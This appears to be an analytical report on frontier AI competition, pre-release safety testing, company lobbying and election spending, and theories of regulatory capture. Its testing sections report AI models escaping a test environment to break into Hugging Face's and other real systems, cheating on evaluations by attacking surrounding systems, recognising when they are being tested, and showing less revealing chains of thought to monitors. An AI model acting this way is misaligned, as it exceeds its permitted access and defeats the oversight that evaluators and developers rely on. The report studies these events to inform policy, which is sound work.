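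Competition was a cause, by Anthropic's own account. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The lack of regulation also mattered, since a binding rule for all companies would have made the promise unnecessary. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that the companies had spent years stalling regulation and that "it's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place".

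Anthropic's revision is the clearest evidence that competition weakens commitments, but it provides almost no evidence about whether competition has made any particular release less safe. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet faced the situation it was preparing for, in which it would have to pause while careless rivals went ahead.

Some of Anthropic's earlier revisions had other causes. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led staff to test often instead of well. It also admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. An outsider who only counted tests would have seen the longer interval as a decline in care.

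### Claude Mythos Preview and the delays in June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company gave access only to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, not to the public. Anthropic wanted them to repair as many flaws as possible before criminals could get a similar model, and offered up to $100 million of free use for the work.

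Anthropic sacrificed sales to the public when it had something its competitors could not match, and some of the organisations it helped were competitors. In June it released a safer version. Dianne Penn, one of its product executives, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

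But the circumstances made restraint easier. A firm with a lead can wait without falling behind. This is when Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the most caution, and when Anthropic's policy still commits it to delay. A large model also uses a lot of scarce computing power, so Anthropic might have had to limit access for a while anyway. Publicity about a model too dangerous to release can also attract business customers. The case shows that a leading developer can hold back a valuable product for about two months. It would have been a harder test if a rival had been about to launch an equally capable model.

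The government caused the next delays in June 2026, when it held up OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI then released its model in stages. Mythos 5 returned for a limited group of users after Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote in a letter seen by Axios that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress".

The two delays show that a government can overcome competitive pressure quickly, even without a settled procedure, but they are not evidence of how careful the companies would have been if left alone. The reaction to the delays also shows how strong that pressure is. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, described a "very rapid treadmill of constant leapfrogging" between laboratories, and the investor Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish" because a developer that cannot sell its best product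 on time is worth less.

Critics feared that Chinese developers would benefit from the delays. Axios reported that in two security evaluations, Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. But if Mantell and Stewart's later estimate of a six-to-seven-month Chinese lag is right, delays of a few weeks mattered much less than critics feared.

### Outside testers and the Hugging Face breach

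By July 2026 some outside testers were complaining, as OpenAI's testers had the year before, that they were getting far less time with new models before release. They told Axios, for its article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that in some cases they had days instead of weeks. Axios did not name the testers or the models, so readers can't check how common this was.

Besides having little time, testers often had to share a single connection to a model with other groups and soon reached its usage limit. A tester with ten days and a low limit may learn less than one with three days and no limit, so the number of days can overstate or understate how much a tester could learn. Larger tests also use more computing power, which has made some too expensive.

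The models have also become harder to test. Many get high scores on routine cybersecurity tests, so those tests cannot distinguish a strong model from a very dangerous one. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, was asked to build a harder test using serious flaws that nobody had made public. To do so responsibly, he said, he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that models increasingly cheat and can learn to recognise when they are taking a test.

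Competition could explain the shorter access and the low usage limits, since every chip that serves a tester is unavailable for customers or research. It does not explain the price of a software flaw or why a model behaves differently in a test. Chan traced the short access and low limits to a more basic problem, testers' dependence on the companies' goodwill. "You have to stay on their good side," he said. Testers who depend on goodwill cannot insist on another two weeks, whatever the company's reason for refusing.

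In the same month, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to exploit software flaws when, without human instruction, they broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

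The breach was a failure of containment, and a longer test before release would not have prevented it. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, argued that outsiders should therefore examine models during training, because a dangerous model can do damage long before its release.

It is harder to say whether competition contributed. OpenAI had been monitoring the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run or test in which a model could use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new, wider monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A company in a race has an obvious reason to avoid using that extra computing power until an accident forces it to. If OpenAI's managers had considered wider monitoring earlier and rejected it to save chips,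 that would be strong evidence against them. If its engineers did not expect a model to escape, the cause was a mistake about capabilities, and the similar breaches at Anthropic suggest that others made the same mistake.

### OpenAI's slowdown and the release of Astra

After the breach, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. On August 7, 2026, it said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the higher of the two danger levels in its framework. A model at this level can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

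The company says these measures caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Because the company was in close competition, its restraint is a better test than Anthropic's in April. It also came before the September 2026 calls for the industry to slow down together.

OpenAI also had reasons other than conscience to delay the release. It had just had an embarrassing accident, and its framework required stronger safeguards during development at this level. The Trump administration was preparing a process for evaluating models before release and had briefed companies on it that week, though a White House official said that OpenAI had informed the administration of the delay voluntarily. Outsiders also can't tell how long the delay was, because OpenAI had not announced a release date.

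The framework was stricter than what OpenAI did. It requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on August 18 it was still rewriting the framework while some work on Astra continued under the new security controls. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating, but a rule that applies only after confirmation gives a company facing competition a reason to delay confirming it.

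On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and said that its safeguards were now sufficient for release. Two days later, 27 days after the first warning, it published the system card and released the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, to some organisations. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at around the same time, so OpenAI had a commercial reason not to wait much longer. This does not show that OpenAI stopped its safety work early.

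OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. In tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%, but 8.5% is still a lot for a model this capable. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore added filters, stricter limits for suspicious accounts, and monitors that can stop a task.

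OpenAI also limited access to its most advanced cybersecurity functions at first to a small group of testers, with other defenders to follow through its Daybreak Blue programme. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their own systems. The limits had a commercial cost because OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue (Fortune, 2026). A company concerned only with short-term revenue would have opened these functions to more customers.

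To find out whether Astra might repeat the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave it very hard or impossible tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is an impressive improvement unless Astra had learned to recognise such tests, which is the problem Chan described.

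The monitors have a related weakness because they rely partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Astra's system card reports a substantial decline in how well the chain of thought reveals what the model is doing, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). OpenAI released its most dangerous model so far with this safeguard less reliable than before, although it had strengthened others.

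The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper is right, a lack of specialised staff could explain some of the short tests that summer. Competition would still be part of the explanation, since a company that hires as many people as OpenAI can choose to hire more testers.

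### Records that could separate the causes

Each of the possible causes should leave a different pattern in a company's records:

| Possible cause | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Rivals' releases | Tests get shorter when a competitor is about to launch, and longer again when none is |
| Better tools | Tests get steadily shorter whatever rivals do, and testers miss no more dangers than before |
| Too few staff | Tests get shorter when each tester has more models to examine |
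| Cost of computing | Usage limits for testers tighten when chips are scarce |
| Government pressure | Several companies delay models soon after an official request |

Besides planned and actual testing times, researchers would need to know which version of a model each group of testers received, how much computing power the group could use, and when the company expected its rivals to launch. The rivals' actual launch dates are public but less useful, because a company can hurry to beat a launch that its rival later postpones.

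Researchers could plausibly study enough releases to tell whether competition shortens testing. Suppose tests usually last 20 days but only 12 when a rival is about to launch, with a standard deviation of 8 days in each case. Researchers would need about 16 releases of each kind, or 32 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If three companies each released six major models a year, and half of those came out close to a rival's launch, collecting 32 releases would take a little under two years. If competition shortened tests by only 4 days, researchers would need about 126 releases, or about seven years' worth. Developers could shorten the wait by publishing the testing dates for models they have already released.

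## What AI companies did with money and lobbying

Frontier developers can keep their testing records private, but American law requires them to report what they spend on federal lobbying, and most have taken public positions on the main AI bills. Large firms are likely to oppose strict rules if the rules mostly cost them money, and to ask for them if the rules mostly keep newcomers out.

### California's two bills

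SB 1047, from 2024, was the strictest of the state bills. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and pay an outside auditor every year. California's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks. Musk supported it, although it would have covered xAI. Anthropic asked legislators to remove the state's power to penalise a developer before any harm had occurred. After they amended the bill, Anthropic told the governor that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this. Anthropic never endorsed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

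SB 53, the disclosure law that California passed a year later, required much less. Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI opposed it and asked the governor to treat a company as complying if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. Meta called the bill a step in the right direction, but only after the legislature had passed it.

### How New York's law shrank

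New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, an AI safety bill, in June 2025. Trade groups that represent Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed it, and Jack Clark of Anthropic criticised it. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to decide, and New York's governors can sign a bill on the condition that the legislature later amends it. San Francisco Public Press reported that technology lobbyists exploited both the time she had and her power to seek amendments.

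Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes Hochul's proposed changes as a complete rewrite. Legislative leaders won some provisions back, and she signed the bill in December on the understanding that the leaders would bring it close to California's law. The start date moved from spring 2026 to January 2027. New York also dropped a requirement for regular independent audits after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

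*New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) reports that a group of technology companies and universities opposed to the RAISE Act spent roughly $17,000 to $25,000 on advertisements that may have reached more than two million people. Nobody outside the governor's office can say how much the advertisements mattered, but *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that Hochul's changes to the bill followed industry lobbying. Matching California's law was also a legitimate aim, because it spares companies from following two sets of rules, but it does not explain the delay.

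OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the version of RAISE that Hochul signed. In June 2026, Amodei listed RAISE among the laws Anthropic had supported. Anthropic did support the final version, but Amodei left out Clark's criticism of the earlier, stricter one.

### Illinois and the first compulsory audits

In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were backing rival bills in Illinois. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have protected developers from some lawsuits over catastrophic harm if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Anthropic supported SB 3261, which would have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress (Fortune, 2026).

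Each company preferred the bill that suited its business. Families of teenagers have sued OpenAI over harm they blame on ChatGPT. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so liability for harm to children would cost it much less.

The legislature passed SB 315 instead, with support from both companies. It applies to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, report dangerous incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, pay for an independent audit every year. No other state requires annual audits. WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill unanimously and that only five senators voted against it.

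The trade groups NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed the bill. They argued that there were no certified auditors or agreed standards yet. TechNet, another trade group, also objected to the audits.

SB 315 placed only a light burden on OpenAI and Anthropic, which both supported it. The auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough. The largest fine is $3 million, less than Anthropic earned in half an hour at its August 2026 rate. The radio station Rewind 93.5 reported that legislators amended the bill to meet concerns from Anthropic and others, and made clear that private citizens could not sue under it. California had required similar disclosures since January, so the companies were already doing most of the work needed to comply.

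### Overriding state laws

Large firms have disagreed most openly about whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. In 2025 OpenAI, Google and Meta supported preemption, and Anthropic opposed it. A budget bill would have banned states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban. A second attempt at preemption failed in December.

President Trump then signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with it. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. The order could not stop her, because a president cannot repeal a state law and the department has to win its challenges in court. Skadden warned in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) that the act could face such a challenge.

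In April 2026 OpenAI was pressing in Washington for federal preemption of state AI laws, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026). In the same month Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee that Illinois, California and New York could help create "a de facto national direction of travel". The two positions are compatible if OpenAI mainly wants uniform rules. Legislators estimate that the three states have about 20% of the country's people but 40% of its AI market, so matching laws there would give OpenAI much of that uniformity without action by Congress.

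The table gives the positions of four developers. A dash means that the company took no clear position of its own.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | Preemption in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then neutral | Supported | Criticised, later supported | Supported | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Opposed | Welcomed final version | Supported | Supported |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | – | Trade groups opposed | Trade group opposed | Supported |
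| Meta | Opposed | Mild praise after passage | Trade groups opposed | Trade group opposed | Supported |

The trade group entries are weaker evidence than the others, because a group can take a position that some of its members dislike. They also show how a large company can oppose a bill without doing so under its own name.

### The EU AI Act

OpenAI's lobbying in Europe is one of the few cases where outsiders can compare what a developer told the public with what it told officials. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable models. A month later TIME published a paper that OpenAI had sent to the European Commission in 2022, when the EU was drafting its AI Act. OpenAI argued in the paper that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. If accepted, this argument would have kept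 such models out of the Act's strictest category. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for a similar outcome.

Altman was asking for a licensing law that did not exist, while his company was trying to narrow a different law that governments were about to pass. That contrast remains even if, as he could answer, he wanted licences only for models far stronger than GPT-3.

Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany also lobbied, and persuaded their governments to resist binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. The final Act still included such rules, which took effect in August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

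In July 2025, Mistral and dozens of other European companies asked for a two-year pause in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission refused, but in November it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the rules could be postponed to August 2028. The proposal did not postpone the duties that already applied to frontier developers, so it mainly helped companies that sell or use AI for high-risk purposes.

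The technology industry spent €151 million on EU lobbying in a year, 55% more than in 2021, according to two campaign groups cited by TechCentral.ie. That total covers every subject, from privacy to competition law, and AI developers account for only part of it.

### Federal lobbying

Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, compiles companies' official US filings in *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The first-quarter figures below come from an earlier Issue One count, which the Tech Oversight Project (2026), another advocacy group, republished.

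| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | Half-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $6.0 million | $13.1 million |
| Alphabet | $4.1 million | $5.3 million | $9.4 million |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million | $3.0 million | $5.6 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $2.0 million | $3.6 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.3 million | $2.6 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million | $2.2 million |

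Amazon is among the AI companies that spend the most on lobbying. It spent $4.4 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

The platform companies spend the most on lobbying, but they also lobby on privacy, taxes, trade and child safety. The specialist developers' spending is growing faster. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61% more than a year earlier (Project On Government Oversight, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026). Meta spent another $5.9 million that quarter (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

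In these filings, a company must name the issues and bills it lobbied on, but it does not have to say whether it was for or against them. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. Its public statements suggest that it wanted more of all three, but the filings do not show whether its lobbyists asked for that in private.

Issue One also alleges that Meta worked privately to add immunity from child safety claims to the proposed Kids Online Safety Act. If that is right, Meta was seeking protection from thousands of existing lawsuits, and spending totals would not have shown it.

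### Who paid for the election groups

AI companies and their backers put far more money into elections than into lobbying. Much of the election money went to super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and related nonprofits before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The nonprofits do not have to name their donors, so the true total may be higher.

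Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest political network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that a newer group, Innovation Council Action, also supports a single national framework. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own committees, which focus on state elections.

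Public First, the main network on the other side, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm in two equal gifts, the second in late July 2026, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). The $40 million was about 11 times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

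*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections. But Earle reports that the nonprofit gave $3 million to a committee supporting a candidate for Congress. Both reports can be true if the $3 million came from other donors. Even so, when Anthropic pays for a group's policy work, the group can spend more of its other money on campaigns, so the condition separates Anthropic from the elections less than it appears to.

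### The primary in New York's 12th district

That candidate was Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a New York City congressional seat. Sledge finds that the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against him, 42% of their primary spending that year. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives slightly higher figures, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spending about $15 million for him.

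Bores lost, although the AI industry had spent nearly twice as much supporting him as opposing him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore kept Bores out of Congress but did not gain an ally in his place. Other politicians may still have taken the attack as a warning that writing an AI bill could bring millions of dollars of advertising against them, but election results cannot measure that effect.

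While OpenAI was supporting an Illinois bill modelled partly on New York's law, a network that its president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund was spending millions in this contest to defeat one of the people who wrote that law. Brockman gave his own money, so his donations are not proof of OpenAI's policy. But a legislator deciding whether to sponsor a strict bill would probably pay more attention to the advertisements than to OpenAI's testimony.

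### The results in November

Both networks spent much less on the general election. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. The table shows the results for some of the main candidates they supported or opposed that year. The amounts come from Stan and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

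| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district (primary) | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary | Buckhout lost in November |
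| Alabama 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |

AI groups could still report many victories, because they also gave to candidates in safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that such donations reward friendly politicians and raise a group's success rate without changing who wins. The races in the table are more informative, but too few to show whether the money helped or hurt. Democrats won control of Congress, and most of the Republicans either network supported in close races lost, probably for reasons that had little to do with AI.

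Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, according to Stan. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline". Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Leading the Future has just over $20 million left, and its task is now harder. Congress twice failed to preempt state laws while Republicans controlled it, and Democrats will take control in January 2027. Democrats may still agree to override state laws in return for stronger federal rules, which is much closer to what Public First wants. The election left the laws in California, New York and Illinois in place.

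### Amodei's proposal for aviation-style approval

Anthropic has meanwhile asked for much more than any state requires. In June 2026 Amodei proposed that the government treat frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft, which must pass an official review before they carry passengers. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo tests by a public agency or by private testers licensed by the government. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

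Amodei's proposal would let the government block a model only over the four dangers he names, and would add safeguards against political favouritism. He promised substantial funding for it, and the second $20 million gift to Public First's nonprofit followed within weeks.

The proposal goes further than the state power that Anthropic asked California to remove in 2024, because it would let the government act before a model had hurt anyone. Claude Mythos Preview gives Amodei a good reason for the change. But Anthropic was far behind OpenAI in revenue in 2024, and by June 2026 it was one of the two leading developers and already ran many of the tests it wanted the law to require. A change of mind about the danger and a change in commercial interest would both have led Anthropic to support the proposal.

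Its analogy with aviation is weakest on the evidence and standards available to regulators. Aircraft inspectors have decades of accident records and well-understood engineering standards, while experts still disagree about what makes a good test of an AI model. A power to block releases would also come too late for accidents during testing, like the Hugging Face breach, though the proposed security and reporting duties might help.

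### How well the two predictions fit

The prediction that large firms oppose strict rules fits the events of 2024 well. Three of the largest developers opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic wanted it weakened. The firms became more supportive as the bills required less. OpenAI's support for a liability shield also fits, as do the trade groups' objections to audits in Illinois. Amodei's proposal is the main exception. Anthropic put $40 million behind its campaign and angered an administration that can hold up its models, so it risked more than a company that only asks for a strict law with no chance of passing.

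The prediction that large firms seek rules to keep rivals out has less support. SB 53 and SB 315 exempt smaller developers from most of their requirements, so they do little to stop a start-up. Trade groups that represent Google and Meta opposed SB 315. Those two companies can afford compliance more easily than anyone, so they should have welcomed such laws if the laws protected large firms in general. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat quoted by Earle, says a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". His explanation fits Anthropic's support for export controls better, since those directly limit its Chinese rivals' access to chips. It could also fit compulsory tests if they closely followed Anthropic's own methods.

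### Market position, business model or belief

A firm's market position explains little of the division. OpenAI and Anthropic are close in capability, sell similar closed models and rent computing power from some of the same companies, yet their leaders funded opposing sides in New York. Google is also among the top three, but it agreed on preemption with Meta, which trails them. Leading the Future draws money from both OpenAI's president and investors who present themselves as defenders of start-ups, so the division is not simply between established firms and newcomers.

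Each company's business model predicts fairly well which policies it asks for. Meta publishes model weights, earns its money from advertising and has many young users, so it has reason to resist rules on open models and liability for harm to children. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in many small companies that would each have to comply with different state laws. Nvidia sells chips and has opposed the export controls that Anthropic wants.

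These explanations work less well for Anthropic. It supported state safety laws more than OpenAI did, even when it was much smaller and a disadvantage would have hurt it most. Belief is the most plausible explanation for that early difference, though a reputation for safety also appeals to business customers. OpenAI opposed California's SB 53 in 2025 but supported Illinois's stricter SB 315 less than a year later, and belief does not explain that change. By then OpenAI was already complying with California's law, and attempts to override it had failed, so accepting a similar law in Illinois added little burden.

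It would be easier to tell whether AI companies lobby out of belief or self-interest if they more often took positions that went against their interests. For example, Anthropic's support for compulsory testing would be stronger evidence of belief if the company maintained it after a government-approved test that it hadn't designed blocked one of its models and passed a rival's.

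## Whether industries capture the rules made for them

Lobbying records show how hard AI companies tried to influence the law, but not how often such efforts succeed or whether the public loses when they do. Economists and political scientists have studied both questions in other industries for more than fifty years and still disagree about what counts as proof.

### Why a small industry can outmatch the public

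Suppose a rule would move $300 million a year from 100 million households to three companies. Each household would lose $3, too little to justify an hour of reading about the rule, while each company would gain $100 million and could afford many lobbyists to win it. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) built a general theory on this imbalance. Voters have to judge many issues at once and know little about most of them, so a politician who refuses an industry's request makes a determined opponent and gains few votes in return. Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit.

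Stigler expected powerful industries to ask above all for limits on newcomers. Quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. Stigler thought the oil industry preferred quotas to a cash subsidy because every new refiner could have claimed a share of the cash.

He tested the theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from railroads. Limits were higher where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads mostly hauled goods over long distances (and so faced less competition from trucks), and where roads were better. These three factors explained about half the variation among states in the limits for four-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. A second test, on when states began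 to license eleven occupations such as barbers and lawyers, gave much weaker results, and more than half of its estimates were not statistically significant.

In 1976 the economist Sam Peltzman amended the theory by assuming that politicians need support from both the industry and its customers. Suppose a monopolist with no production costs sells 10 − *p* million units at a price of *p* dollars. It earns the most, $25 million, at a price of $5. At $4 it would earn $24 million, and its customers would be $5.5 million better off. A politician who forced the price down to $4 would barely annoy the industry and would please many voters. Peltzman therefore expected regulated prices to settle between the competitive level and the monopoly level.

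Peltzman also pointed out that rules that benefit health or safety can still favour large firms. Drug trials and the bank rules of 2010 cost small companies more in proportion to their size, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). But politics can favour small firms too. Stigler found that the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used, compared with 3.8% for the largest, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. The exemptions for smaller AI developers in California and Illinois fit that pattern better than they fit the idea that rules always protect the biggest firms.

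Even admirers of Stigler's article think he went too far. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket, which is published by the University of Chicago research centre named after him, calls overclaiming the article's most notable weakness and gives his sentence about industries acquiring regulation as the main example.

### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people diagnose capture far too easily. They ask anyone who alleges it to do three things:

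- define the public interest in a way that others could show to be mistaken
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
- show that the industry intended this, and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move

Neither a motive nor a benefit is enough to prove that an industry has captured its regulator, because almost every industry would like easier rules and nearly every rule helps somebody. Carpenter and Moss give the example of a letter from 1892 in which Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to try to get the new Interstate Commerce Commission abolished. Olney expected the commission to take the railroads' side more and more as it aged. The letter shows only what one interested lawyer predicted, though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture.

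The Civil Aeronautics Board kept new airlines off the main American routes for 40 years. Carpenter and Moss think it probably comes closest of any American case to meeting the test for regulatory capture, but they still find the evidence of the airlines' intent and influence incomplete.

Capture can be treated as a matter of degree. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one. Under weak capture, the industry has reduced the rule's benefits, but the public still gains from having it. Critics often go straight from alleging capture to demanding deregulation, which makes sense only if the capture is strong.

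An industry can also capture regulation by weakening it, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. They describe how federal agencies stopped states from applying their mortgage laws to national banks in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. They argue that firms can more easily agree to campaign for lighter rules, which may help all of them, than for barriers that help some and hurt others. The AI industry has likewise campaigned for Congress to override state laws, but Congress has so far refused.

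The standard's inventors accept that it will miss some real cases, because it requires evidence of intent and companies rarely write down that they want to harm the public. Defining the public interest is also difficult. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that researchers could define it by the laws Congress has passed, and look for cases where an agency served the industry instead of carrying out those laws. This works well for agencies, but it cannot show whether an industry captured the law itself.

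### What researchers have measured

Before an American agency issues a rule, it usually has to publish a draft and invite public comments. Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. Only comments from businesses influenced the final rules, and they had more influence when they made up a larger share of the total. This is good evidence that companies can change a rule, but it doesn't show that the changes hurt the public. A company may be the only one to notice that a draft requires a valve that won't fit existing machines, and everyone benefits if the agency corrects the mistake.

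Agencies also cite many comments that they do not follow. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) describes a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. The agencies may have wanted to show a court that they had considered every argument. But companies can also influence a rule in private. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied 90 federal rules on toxic substances and found that regulated firms dominated both informal meetings with officials and the detailed comments, according to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*.

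In *A Fistful of Dollars*, Igan, Mishra and Tressel (2011) looked for effects of lobbying by American mortgage lenders before the 2008 crisis. They combined lobbying reports with data on almost 9,000 lenders in 378 metropolitan areas. Lenders that lobbied harder on mortgage rules made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes, expanded their lending faster, and more quickly increased the share of their loans that they sold to investors. In 2008, more borrowers fell behind on their payments in areas where these lenders had grown fastest. These lenders were also more likely to receive bailout money.

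Igan and colleagues checked whether lobbying on unrelated financial issues also went with risky lending, and used a lender's distance from Washington to measure the cost of lobbying. Even so, they do not claim that lobbying caused the risky loans, because reckless lenders may have had more reason to lobby. They also report that 93% of the bills to tighten lending rules from 1999 to 2006 never became law, but well over 90% of all bills in Congress fail. The study therefore shows who wanted lax rules and what they did under them, but not that their lobbying produced the rules.

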